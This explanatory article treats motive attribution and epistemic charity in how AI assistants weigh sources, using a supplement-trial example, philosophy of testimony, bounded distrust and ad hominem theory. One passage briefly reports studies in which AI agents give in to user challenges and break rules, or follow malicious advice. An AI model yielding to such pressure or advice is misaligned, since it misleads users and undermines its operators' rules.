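# Motive attribution and charity in how AI systems evaluate sources

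## Interests, bias and dishonesty in a source

Motive attribution means explaining what a source says by its interests, aims or loyalties instead of by the facts it reports. People do it when they discount a salesman's praise of his own cars, and social psychologists have studied it for decades. AI assistants, which are programs built on language models, now read web pages, studies, adverts and other people's advice to answer users' questions, and they need some way to decide how far a source's interests should lower their trust in it. An assistant that ignores motives can be misled by anyone with something to sell, while one that attributes them freely becomes cynical and may treat contrary evidence as proof of deceit. The opposite habit, reading a source as reasonable and sincere unless there is evidence against it, is called epistemic charity.

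A source can be a person, a news outlet, a company, a study, a web page or another AI agent. Its interests are whatever it stands to gain or lose if readers believe it, whether or not this affects what it says.

Suppose a user with sore knees asks an assistant whether a food supplement works, and the assistant finds three pages. The first is the report of a clinical trial, paid for by the supplement's maker, in which people who took the supplement had less pain than people who took a placebo. The second is a newspaper column whose author calls the supplement a swindle. The third is a notice in which the regulator tells the maker that the company has not backed up the health claims on its label.

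The assistant cannot test the supplement, so it depends on testimony, meaning claims that it must take on someone else's word. It would have almost nothing to tell the user if it followed John Locke, who thought that other people's opinions add nothing to our knowledge even when they happen to be true, a view that Sperber, Clément and colleagues discuss in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes language models as "epistemic intermediaries", which have to evaluate sources that disagree as well as aggregate them. Here, two pages disagree with one, and the assistant can't determine the supplement's effect on knees just by counting them.

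The assistant can redo the arithmetic in the trial report or look up whether the columnist quotes people correctly. It cannot check whether the researchers recorded the pain scores honestly, so there it has to consider who is making the claim. Human readers do much the same. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026), a paper mainly about how people judge AI answers, draws on research in which readers turn to the source when the content exceeds their competence or a claim conflicts with what they already believe. With a human author, they can consider what the author stands to gain, the reputation at stake, and the record of earlier claims, and they can trace the claim back to whoever made it first.

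Everyone behind the three pages in the example has aims. The maker wants sales, and the researchers may want another grant from the maker. The columnist wants readers and perhaps a reputation for exposing quacks. The regulator's officials want to look watchful and avoid losing in court. It is easy to notice only the maker's aims. In *Beware of vested interests*, an experiment on how people read statistical evidence, participants saw a claim about chocolate milk from an industry lobbyist, a spokesperson for public health insurance or a university scientist. The researchers counted both the lobbyist and the spokesperson as interested parties. Yet participants who interpreted the figures correctly saw an attempt to deceive only when the lobbyist argued in favour of chocolate milk. That may be a fair judgment about lobbyists, but it suggests that readers notice some interests and miss others.

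### From having an interest to lying

"The company paid for that trial" can mean at least four things, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

| Claim about the source | The maker's trial | The hostile column |
|---|---|---|
| It has an interest | The maker sells more if readers believe the result | The columnist gains readers by exposing quacks |
| The interest influenced what it says | The researchers chose a flattering comparison because the maker hoped for a good result | The columnist left out the trial because a mixed verdict makes dull copy |
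| It is biased but sincere | The researchers know only the maker's data and believe in the product | The columnist has met only people whom the supplement failed |
| It is lying | The researchers hid the patients who got worse | The columnist invented a patient |

A source may have an interest without being biased by it, and may be biased without being dishonest. When a product's maker funds a trial, a line of small print in the report is enough to establish that the maker has an interest. Saying that the interest influenced the report means that the researchers would have written something different without the maker's money. To show that, a critic needs evidence about how they ran the trial or about how such trials usually go. A charge of lying needs further evidence, because it concerns what the researchers believed when they wrote the report.

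A source can also be biased without having an interest in the matter. A columnist who has met only disappointed customers is biased even if the column earns nothing. And some interests give a source reason to be truthful. Sperber and colleagues observe that misinforming people one deals with repeatedly can damage one's reputation and harm one in the long run, and that true information is generally easier to manage than false information when both would serve the speaker equally well. A maker whose supplement works has good reason to pay for an honest trial.

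Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, classify bias by whether it comes from a person's information, reasoning or intentions. Someone who watches a single partisan channel has biased information, and someone whose loyalty to a group distorts their conclusions has biased reasoning, but both can be sincere. Young and de-Wit count lying, speaking without regard for the truth, and the spin that politicians use to avoid admitting awkward facts as biases of intention. Spin is hard to place in the table because it need not involve any false statements. If a trial report leaves out a second, disappointing trial, every sentence in it may be true, but its authors have still told readers less than they know.

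### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken drew a distinction that handles this case better. A source has a knowledge bias when what it has learned or believes is slanted, and a reporting bias when what it is willing to say is slanted compared with what it believes. Lying is the extreme form of reporting bias, and the missing second trial is a milder one.

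*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, Wood's 1978 master's thesis, describes an experiment that tested the distinction with students. The students read about a small town whose main industry threatened a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk polluting the river for good. The researchers described the issue so that readers would start out neutral. The students then learned about a lawyer running for mayor, who argued for the environmental side in a campaign speech. Some knew whether his background was with industrial or environmental interests. Others knew whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

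When a lawyer with an environmental background argued as the students expected, they judged him sincere but thought his past had biased his view of the facts. He persuaded them less than a lawyer from the industrial side who made the same case. When he showed reporting bias by telling an environmentalist audience what it wanted to hear, the students also judged him insincere, and he again persuaded them poorly.

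Wood explains the pattern with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Listeners are less inclined to attribute a speaker's position to the facts when his past or audience already explains it. If his past or audience would push him the other way, the facts seem the most likely reason for his position. The comparison between the two lawyers doesn't show how much of the gap is a penalty for saying what listeners expect and how much is a bonus for saying the opposite. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. If that result is typical, a good part of the effect is a reward for speaking against one's apparent leanings.

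The experiment is also limited because it measured what students thought of the lawyer, and people can be wrong about who is biased. Young and de‐Wit point to studies in which people see more bias in sources whose claims they find implausible and in people whose politics they reject. A user who already loves the supplement is likely to find the columnist biased even if the columnist has given little reason to think so.

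Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty returned to sincere bias in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (2020). Earlier research on credibility had mostly treated bias as a form of untrustworthiness or left it out. In one of their experiments, reported by Courthouse News, 169 undergraduates read a fictional story about aid workers in the Congo who had to send scarce resources either to the village where an Ebola outbreak began or to a larger city nearby. One aid worker, Roger, favoured the village. Students who learned that he had once served there with the Peace Corps found his advice less credible than the other students did. Wallace stresses that the students saw all the aid workers as honest and competent. They just thought Roger could not be objective. He had nothing to gain, so he was biased without having an interest in the ordinary sense.

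Wallace argues that an honest but biased source still helps one understand the side it favours, whereas "untrustworthy sources may never be that useful". An older experiment suggests how people use biased sources. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (1979), Birnbaum and Stegner asked people to value used cars from a standard guide price and an estimate by someone who had inspected the car. The inspector was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral, and had more or less mechanical skill. Birnbaum and Stegner treat expertise and bias as separate properties. Expertise is how closely a source's reports track what later checks reveal, and bias is how far, and in which direction, the reports tend to be off. A used-car salesman and an insurance adjuster can both know exactly what a car is worth, even if the salesman quotes high and the adjuster quotes low.

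The judgments fitted a model in which people first correct the estimate for its expected lean and then average it with the guide price, giving more weight to a more expert source. Leaving out the judge's initial impression, the model is

judged value = (*w*₁ × guide price + *w*₂ × (estimate + correction)) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

where *w*₁ is the weight of the guide price and *w*₂ grows with the inspector's expertise. Take a guide price of $500, an estimate of $700 from the seller's friend and, for illustration, a correction of minus $100. With equal weights the judged value is $550, where a neutral inspector's $700 would have produced $600. If the friend knows little about cars and gets half the weight, the figures are about $533 and $567. The lean takes off $50 in the expert's case and about $33 in the amateur's, because people were relying on the expert more to begin with. Birnbaum and Stegner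 found this pattern in their data: expertise amplified the effect of bias.

A reader can correct for a source's bias only by knowing roughly which way the source leans and how far. A liar's claims can be wrong by any amount. Bias also doesn't make a source wrong every time. In a thought experiment by Young and de‐Wit, a politician has defended a string of his own party's disastrous policies, and an interviewer asks him about one that succeeded. He will praise it and be right, but a listener who had merely judged him unreliable would have expected another falsehood.

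### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for the general capacity to check whether a source is competent and honest and whether what it communicates is plausible. They hold that a reliable informant must be competent, which means having genuine information on the point, and benevolent, which means intending to share it with this audience. Motivational vigilance is the part of epistemic vigilance that tracks a source's intentions and incentives. Knowledge bias is a defect in the informant's information, while reporting bias is a defect in the informant's willingness to share it. An interest can produce both, because money can change what researchers believe as well as what they publish, so checking only for lies would miss much of the resulting bias.

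One argument is that a source's motives are a more serious worry than its competence. Other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't, so relying on their competence should usually help us, but their interests rarely match ours exactly. This argument compares people with other people and applies only loosely to an AI assistant, since a model may well know more pharmacology than a columnist does.

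Competence and benevolence both vary with the topic, the audience and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". A capsule's maker is probably a good authority on how many milligrams it contains, but a doubtful one on whether it works better than a rival's. Judging sources this finely takes effort, and people often settle for a general impression. Lies are also hard to spot from behaviour, even for trained observers and even when the liar is three years old, according to the research that Sperber and colleagues review.

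The psychologist Daniel Gilbert disagreed that people are vigilant by nature, arguing that the mind accepts what it hears and rejects it only afterwards, with extra work. In his experiments, participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that marked it as true or false. When distracted at the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care about a Monishna. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Trusting by default and checking only when circumstances call for it also has a problem in principle, because a reader must already be paying some attention to notice those circumstances.

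Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people are unafraid because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

### Two errors and their costs

A reader can err by trusting a manipulative source or by dismissing an honest one. If the researchers rigged the trial and the assistant passes on the result, the user pays every month for a useless capsule and may put off seeing a doctor. If the trial was sound and the assistant dismisses it because of who funded it, the user goes without something that would have helped. Dismissing a source can also leave the user more gullible. For example, an assistant that attributes the regulator's notice to bureaucratic self-protection in effect sides with the capsule's maker.

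Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, describe the same dilemma for AI agents whose users argue with them. An agent that gives in to every challenge can end up giving wrong answers and breaking rules, while one that never gives in can't be corrected. It is easy to reduce either error by making more of the other, but reducing both requires the ability to tell reliable claims from unreliable ones.

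Whether trusting bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice depends on the task and on who is advising the assistant. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave agents advice on browsing, shopping and coding tasks. Malicious advice lowered the agents' success by about 41 percentage points on average, and benevolent advice raised it by about 20. On those averages, an agent that followed all advice would do better than one that followed none if fewer than about a third of its advisers were malicious. That share is presumably higher among supplement sellers than among publishers of train timetables.

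## What charity toward a source requires

Being charitable toward a source can mean three things. Interpretive charity means reading its words in a sense that a reasonable person might intend. A presumption of sincerity means supposing that whoever wrote it believes its claims, and a presumption of truth means accepting those claims as true. Epistemic charity includes only the first two, so an assistant can be fully charitable toward a source and still think it is wrong.

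### Sense, sincerity and truth

The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson arrived at interpretive charity by considering a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. Quine thought that if the linguist's translation has people asserting obvious absurdities, the translation is probably wrong. Davidson went further and held that nobody can interpret speakers without taking most of their beliefs to be true. C. A. J. Coady built an argument for trusting testimony on this idea, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* illustrates with a group of Martians. To learn their words, we'd have to assume that the sounds they make around a thing generally refer to it, so if we can understand them, what they say must generally be true. Peter Graham replied by imagining honest people who understand one another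 perfectly but perceive or remember so badly that most of their beliefs about anything out of sight are false. If Graham is right, understanding a columnist's claims about knee supplements doesn't guarantee that they're true.

Paul Grice's cooperative principle says that listeners in everyday conversation assume a speaker is being clear and relevant, giving as much information as the conversation needs, and saying what is true as far as the speaker knows. Listeners use this assumption to work out what the speaker means beyond the words. For example, a driver who asks for petrol and is told there is a garage round the corner infers that the garage is probably open.

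Suppose the hostile columnist writes that the capsules "do nothing" and that the company is "robbing pensioners". Both statements are literally false, since the capsules have some effect on the body and the company hasn't stolen anything. A charitable reader takes the columnist to mean that the capsules relieve pain no better than a placebo and that the company charges a lot for them. The reader can also accept that the columnist believes this after meeting a dozen customers whose knees still hurt. An assistant can still reject the claim without speculating about the columnist's motives, because a dozen disappointed customers can't show how they would have felt without the capsules, and the trial had a placebo group for that comparison.

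A source can also be insincere but right. Jennifer Lackey's example, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a biology teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because the school board requires it. Lackey holds that the pupils gain knowledge from the teacher, though Robert Audi doubts that they can gain it from someone who would deceive them to keep her job. Either way, what they learned is true. A capsule maker who privately thinks his product is worthless may likewise print an accurate list of ingredients because the law requires one.

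Charity can apply to whole arguments as well as sentences. *How to Disagree* (Sunstein, 2026) discusses the Rapoport Rules, which require critics to state an opponent's argument vividly and charitably, and to stress what they accept in it and have learned from it. An assistant following these rules would give the columnist's best point, perhaps that people paid for months without relief, before explaining why it doesn't settle the matter.

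### The case for believing by default

Some philosophers defend a presumption of truth. They hold that a hearer may believe what people say without first gathering evidence that the speakers are reliable, as long as nothing counts against it.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that trust in what others tell us is natural, much as sight is, and that it comes with a natural tendency to tell the truth. If people learned to trust others from experience, he reasoned, trust would be weakest in infancy and would grow with experience. In fact, small children believe almost everything they are told, and adults learn to be more cautious. By this reasoning, we shouldn't need proof that testimony is reliable before we believe it, just as we don't need proof that our eyes work before we believe them.

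The observation about children shows only that trust comes early. To conclude that we have a right to trust others, Reid also needs the claim that speakers tend to tell the truth, which could be true in a village and false in a marketplace. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* treats the childhood tendency as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", that people learn to override as they grow up. Different people may learn different overrides, which would explain why two adults can react differently to the same sales pitch.

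Tyler Burge's argument, from 1993, doesn't depend on any facts about human nature. He defends the Acceptance Principle, which, as Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains, entitles a person to accept an intelligible proposition that someone presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. In outline the argument runs:

1. An intelligible message that someone presents as true comes, on the face of it, from a rational source.
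2. Reason is a guide to truth.
3. An intelligible assertion is therefore, on the face of it, a sign of truth.
4. So a hearer may accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to.

The second step is doubtful because reason helps liars choose what to say as well as helping people form true beliefs, and a good lie is perfectly intelligible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument would work equally well in a world where most speakers were unreliable, and it is hard to accept that hearers there would have the same entitlement. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) objects on more practical grounds that Burge's view can't adequately separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. An assistant needs to make that distinction when, for example, a supplement's website quotes a dentist as an authority on knees.

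According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume others are honest and don't consider the alternative until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to deceive, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. Levine thinks this habit serves them well because most people lie rarely, and a few prolific liars tell a large share of all lies. People who try to spot lies from a speaker's manner are right only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

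If 95 of every 100 statements are honest, a listener who trusts every speaker judges 95 of them correctly, while one who judges by manner, at that rate of success, gets about 54 right. If only half the statements are honest, the trusting listener is right half the time and loses the advantage. The argument therefore depends on how many speakers in a given setting are honest. Despite its name, the theory also supports a presumption of sincerity more than one of truth, because honest people pass on many falsehoods that a count of lies leaves out.

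### The demand for independent grounds

David Hume thought that testimony gets its authority only from our observation that witnesses usually tell the truth and that the facts usually match their reports. On this view, believing someone is an ordinary inference. The person says something, people like that have been reliable about such things, so it is probably true.

Critics object that nobody has made enough observations, since someone who checks Alice's word by asking Bill then has to check Bill's by asking somebody else. James Van Cleve answers that he has personally confirmed thousands of small reports, such as where to find the beer or the toilet, and that what matters is how many of his checks succeeded, even if he checked few reports overall. His reply is fair up to a point, but confirming reports about where to find beer is weak support for believing people about clinical trials.

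Elizabeth Fricker avoids the difficulty by requiring only that a hearer have grounds for trusting this speaker on this subject and occasion, not evidence that testimony in general is reliable. She also thinks the hearer should watch the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, and that it is gullible not to do so. Her best example is a random blogger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents the objection that, if hearers need no positive grounds, a reader could be justified in believing the blogger merely because the reader has no reason for doubt.

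Fricker's opponents have a good example too. A traveller in a foreign country asks for directions, and a stranger says the hotel is three blocks down the road. The traveller knows nothing about this person, yet it seems reasonable to start walking. Tim Kenyon, who defends a view like hers, replies that the situation can give the traveller grounds for believing the stranger. For instance, strangers seldom gain anything by misdirecting tourists, but the same can't be assumed of bloggers.

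Psychologists have found evidence that people are poor at noticing falsehoods. This creates more trouble for Fricker, because watching a speaker gives no grounds for trust if the watcher can't tell good signs from bad. An assistant reading a web page has no speaker to watch, but it can look up corrections, funding and past claims, which are probably better evidence than a speaker's face.

In practice the two camps are close. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, who side with Reid, agree that hearers should stay alert for signs of unreliability. The camps still disagree about how to treat a source when there is no evidence either way, a situation an assistant faces constantly. An assistant could hardly satisfy the stricter versions of Hume's standard, which require grounds that don't themselves rest on testimony, because a language model learns most of what it knows from text that other people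 wrote.

### From conversation to search results

The traveller chose the stranger more or less at random, but a search engine chooses most of the pages that an assistant reads, and the people who wrote them may have worked hard to get them chosen. Suppose that sellers wrote 50 of the 1,000 pages that discuss the supplement. If each of those pages is twenty times as likely as one of the others to reach the top results, slightly more than half of the top results will come from sellers. The honest majority that Levine describes may therefore not be a majority on the first page of results.

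Conversation has other protections that the web often lacks. Richard Moran, Edward Hinchman and other philosophers hold that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which lightens the hearer's burden. A friend who recommends the capsules will have to face the buyer later. Whoever wrote an unsigned page has given no assurance to anyone in particular. Goldberg points out that even when someone does take responsibility, the hearer may have a duty to choose that person well, as a client has to choose a lawyer.

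Burge's first step also looks weaker now that programs can fill a website with fluent advice. Fluency used to be decent evidence that a person had thought about the subject. We can surely still learn from machine-generated messages, such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an automated call from a credit card company about suspicious charges. But the call deserves belief because the system is reliable and the company has a reason to keep it accurate.

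Interpretive charity applies to the web with little change, because a reader has to understand a page before using it. The presumption of sincerity suits a retired nurse's blog better than advertising copy, whose writer may have no opinion of the product. The presumption of truth is the hardest to carry over. When someone wrote a page to persuade, or paid for its high ranking, Fricker's demand for some positive reason to believe a source seems the better policy. This needn't be uncharitable, because an assistant can withhold belief without accusing anyone. If it finds only an anonymous blog in favour of the capsules, it can tell the user that it found the claim but couldn't confirm it.

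### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is the maxim that one shouldn't blame malice for what stupidity would adequately explain. It applies once a reader has found a mistake, so it lets the reader keep presuming that the source is sincere but gives no reason to believe what the source says.

Suppose the columnist writes that a month's supply costs $90 when it costs $60. Wikipedia's *Postulate absence of malice*, an essay for the encyclopedia's volunteer editors, recommends asking how someone could have made a bad edit without malice and, if there is an innocent explanation, giving it on the article's talk page. The columnist, for example, may have looked up the price of the larger pack. The advice is partly meant to keep quarrels from getting worse, since an editor who makes a personal attack will probably meet with suspicion in return. An innocent explanation is also usually more likely, because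 people make careless mistakes constantly, while deliberate sabotage takes a purpose and some effort. The essay concedes, though, that interested parties gain more from corrupting an article as Wikipedia's reputation grows, so assuming a mistake is less safe when someone stands to gain a lot from deception.

The charitable assumption that errors are careless fails most clearly when they repeatedly favour one side, because careless mistakes should fall in both directions. If a manufacturer's website overstates a product's pain relief, omits a side effect and rounds every price down, carelessness is no longer an adequate explanation, though how much each error should count depends on how often honest carelessness would produce it. Leaving an error in place after someone has pointed it out is also suspicious, because carelessness explains it less well.

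If a website's errors all favour the product, carelessness may not explain them, but the cause needn't be malice either. A sincere admirer of the product might double-check bad news and let good news through. Hanlon's razor offers a choice between stupidity and malice, and bias fits neither very well. *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017) defends pointing out in public that people are following a pattern that distorts discussion, but denies that acting in bad faith makes anyone intrinsically bad. An assistant can similarly tell the user that the website's errors all favour the product, without claiming to know why.

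### Bounded distrust

Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and Zack M. Davis have argued at length about how to read sources you already distrust. They belong to the rationalists, a loose group of bloggers who write about how to reason well. Many of the group are connected with the forum LessWrong.

In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines a liberal who distrusts the conservative channel Fox News and sees it report, with live footage, that a gunman has shot twenty people in Yankee Stadium. Alexander thinks the liberal is right to believe the report, because Fox slants its coverage but doesn't invent massacres. Slanting brings more complaints from people who complain anyway, while inventing a massacre would cause a scandal that might shut the channel down. A reader who knows roughly which kinds of dishonesty an outlet avoids can learn a good deal from it without trusting it.

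Alexander's example from the other side is a *Washington Post* article that portrayed Abraham Lincoln as a friend of Karl Marx. Its author called it "nearly guaranteed" that Lincoln regularly read Marx, because Lincoln read a newspaper that published Marx's work. The author also reported a message of appreciation to Marx's organisation without mentioning that it was part of a form letter. Alexander found that the article's statements were mostly literally true but still left a naive reader with a false belief. He would still believe the *Post* when it reports that nobody rigged the 2020 election, because every major institution examined that question, while hardly anyone examined Lincoln's reading habits.

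Articles like this one mislead readers through interpretive charity. Grice's cooperative listener assumes that the mention of the newspaper is relevant, and so concludes that Lincoln knew Marx's work, which the evidence doesn't support. An assistant that summarises the article in the natural way will pass on this false impression, possibly as fact. When a source has some reason to mislead, the assistant should separately work out what the words strictly commit the author to.

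Alexander made a broader claim in "The Media Very Rarely Lies", which he defended against readers' counterexamples in "Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying" (2022). He argues that even fringe outlets rarely make up facts and instead mislead by reporting true ones selectively and without context. The conspiracy site Infowars, for example, suggested that the Sandy Hook school shooting never happened because an FBI report listed no murders there that year. The report did list none, because its figures came from local police and state police had investigated the shooting. Another site reported a real poll in which 7.9% of respondents said the covid vaccine had killed someone in their family, while 3.5% said someone in their household had died of covid. Alexander can only guess what went wrong with the poll, but he rejects it because it would imply several million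 vaccine deaths, which nobody could hide.

This defence relies on a narrow idea of lying, in which an outlet that repeats a politician's false claim counts as truthful as long as the politician did make it. The evidence is also a handful of articles that Alexander and his readers picked, and a random sample might look different. Explaining one Infowars article doesn't account for the $965 million defamation verdict over the claim that the bereaved parents were actors, and that claim is hard to describe as a true fact taken out of context. But none of this refutes his weaker point that somebody still has to judge which facts matter, even when every sentence on a page is true.

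Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), accepts the central idea but doubts that the lines are still where Alexander puts them. He believes the stadium report because it makes specific physical claims, a falsehood would come out quickly and hurt Fox badly, the story doesn't suit Fox's politics, there is live footage, and Fox doesn't usually tell lies of this kind. If there were no footage and the story came from CNN or MSNBC, whose politics he thinks it does suit, his confidence would fall to about 95%. He also warns that an outlet may sacrifice its whole reputation for a single lie if the stakes are high enough.

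Mowshowitz thinks that the old rules largely held in 1995 and that by 2022 outlets could break them with much less penalty. Alexander writes that we all know where the lines are, but Mowshowitz says he isn't sure himself. Neither writer measures how often outlets cross them, so their disagreement rests mostly on impressions. If the rules have weakened, language models may misjudge an outlet because they learned its habits from text that is years out of date.

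Mowshowitz later condensed his advice into *how to bounded distrust* (2023). He says that headlines may contradict the articles beneath them, and that the body of an article will usually avoid statements someone could physically disprove but may attribute almost any claim to almost any "expert". He also tells readers to treat omissions as evidence, on the theory that the author would have included anything stronger that was available. One reader tried the rules on a Reuters report about protesters storming government buildings in Brazil. The report didn't mention frightened staff, so the reader inferred that the buildings were empty, and a Vox article described the congress building as mostly empty. But the exercise also led the reader to an interpretation that they said would normally sound like a crazy conspiracy theory. The method evidently takes skill, and Alexander admits that people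 without that skill may be safer distrusting everything than believing everything.

### Assuming bad faith

Zack M. Davis, in *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), questions whether good faith is a useful idea. Davis defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent ones, which is different from ill will. A uniformed soldier who openly shoots at the enemy is acting in good faith, unless the soldier first waves a white flag to feign surrender. Davis argues that bad faith in this sense is everywhere, because evolution favoured people who believed what was useful for them to believe and persuaded others of it.

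Davis's main evidence is that disagreements last. If one friend thinks a concert is on Thursday and the other has just read on the website that it's on Friday, they stop disagreeing at once, since both only want the right date. Davis infers that people who argue for years must want something besides the right answer. One reader objected that people who start from different assumptions can honestly go on disagreeing, and that seems to be a gap in the argument. The maker's researchers and the columnist have also met different patients and trust different experts, and neither can simply look up the answer.

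Davis and Levine conflict less than they seem to, because Levine counts lies, and many of the hidden motives Davis describes belong to people who believe what they are saying. Davis thinks the difference between bias and deception usually matters little when deciding what to believe. Someone who calls a green apple red misleads the listener equally whether they are lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses. The difference appears when someone objects, because a biased person will often give way to a good argument, while a liar will add more lies. This probably understates the difference, since people can also correct for a steady bias, as they did with the used-car estimates.

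Davis does not recommend shunning people with hidden motives, since that would leave nobody to talk to. A reader can instead stick to the content and treat motives as off topic, or propose a specific motive and let the other person answer. Davis prefers the first approach for most people most of the time. A general charge of bad faith is too vague to help with either.

Judging only the content works well for arguments, which a reader can assess without knowing who made them. It works less well for testimony, such as the pain scores in the maker's trial, which an assistant has to take on someone else's word. Davis partly allows for this, noting that how evidence reaches people affects what they should conclude from it.

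Another reader thought the essay had missed the purpose of assuming good faith, which is to stop quarrels from escalating while each side reads the worst into the other's mistakes. An assistant has no quarrel with the columnist, but its user might, particularly after taking the capsules for a year. If the assistant tells this user that the column leaves out the trial, the user can check that and the columnist could explain it, whereas a remark about bad faith would only give them something to fight about.

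## When a source's interest is evidence against its claim

Logic textbooks often class appeals to motive as fallacies. On this view, whether the supplement relieves pain depends on what it does in the knee, not on the maker's profits. A glossary from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill lists two such errors. A circumstantial ad hominem is trying to discredit a claim by referring to the circumstances of the person who makes it, and the genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its origin. Someone who argues "the company paid for the trial, so the capsules don't work" commits both.

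In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis complained about a related habit, that of assuming opponents are wrong and explaining how they came to be so silly, without ever refuting them. He called it Bulverism after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who discovers it as a small boy when his father says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third and his mother answers that he only says so because he is a man. Lewis thought that one must show that people are wrong before explaining why. If a man has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance, nobody can find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying his psychology. They have to check the sums, and his wish for money becomes a useful explanation only if the sums are wrong.

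Lewis is right about cases where the reader can do the sums. But suppose the same man applies for a loan and tells the bank about his large balance without bringing any statements. The lender can't check, and would be foolish to treat the applicant's word like an independent accountant's. Wanting the loan makes his statement weaker evidence of a large balance, because he would be tempted to say the same thing if he were broke, though it doesn't make the balance itself any smaller.

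### When an attack on the source is fair

Philosophers who study everyday argument now mostly accept some attacks of this kind, but their terminology is confusing. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, use "circumstantial" only for accusations of inconsistency, such as pointing out that a politician who favours military action was once a conscientious objector. They call an appeal to someone's interests the bias type of ad hominem. This is almost the reverse of an accusation of inconsistency, since the critic complains that the person's opinions fit their interests too well.

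In Krabbe and Walton's main example, Bob and Wilma are discussing acid rain. Wilma says that reports exaggerate the problem and that dealing with it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider this a good contribution to the discussion, assuming Wilma hadn't mentioned the connection herself. It puts a burden on her, which she can meet by, for instance, citing an independent agency that investigated and reached the same conclusion. The danger is that listeners will treat Bob's point as conclusive.

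Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, suggests testing a personal attack by asking whether evidence supports the accusation, whether the person's character matters in the discussion, and whether the attacker concludes that the argument deserves less weight or that it should be rejected outright. In his example, a child answers a parent's warning about cigarettes with "You smoke yourself". The child has a point if he only doubts the parent's sincerity, but he is making a mistake if he dismisses the evidence that smoking damages the lungs. Walton thinks it is often reasonable for lawyers to attack a witness's credibility in cross-examination, because the court is relying on the witness's honesty.

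The same move can be abusive. Walton's *Poisoning the Well* (2006) analyses attacks meant to silence an opponent. Krabbe and Walton describe a journalist who says that a politician can never assess a question objectively because he belongs to his party. If listeners accept this, even a good argument from the politician would make no difference.

*Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* makes the more radical argument that a fallacy, as usually defined, is always a mistake, so a move that is sometimes legitimate can't be one. This is largely a dispute about the word "fallacy". Walton himself, according to Scientific American, sees fallacies of this sort as corruptions of good arguments. On either view, an assistant needs to know how much less weight an interested source deserves, and it can't work that out from Walton's questions. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer praises the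 richness of Walton's approach but makes a similar, more general complaint that Walton hasn't developed the argument patterns so that following them leads to true beliefs, and that many of them are fallacious by that standard.

### Choosing between two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman is more concerned with true beliefs. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

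- the arguments that each expert gives, and how each answers the other
- whether further experts agree
- what other experts think of the two, including any formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

An assistant comparing the maker's researchers with the columnist is in roughly the position of Goldman's novice, although it may know more about medicine.

Goldman argues from common sense that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that reason makes the person less credible. He counts sincere bias as well as lying. His example is an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. The witness has a financial reason to give strong testimony in every trial, because future work depends on it. Goldman adds that interests are often among the easier facts for a novice to find out.

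But his rule applies only when the novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for preferring either. It doesn't cover the supplement case, because the columnist has an interest too. Goldman also doesn't dwell on the risk that hurried readers will probably rely too much on funding because it is easy to check. A funding statement takes seconds to read, while a trial's methods may take an hour.

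Some biases affect a whole field. Researchers competing for money and recognition may all exaggerate how strongly their evidence supports their findings, especially to outsiders. A novice who consults more experts from the same field then hears the same exaggeration and can't detect it from any individual funding statement.

The other kinds of evidence have their own problems. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to reply, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise, even to a novice who can't assess the rebuttals. Smooth delivery is a weaker sign, since coaching can produce it. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today sometimes become easy to check later. Few people can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. If the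 supplement's maker announced three years ago that a larger trial would soon confirm its results, an assistant can look up whether one did.

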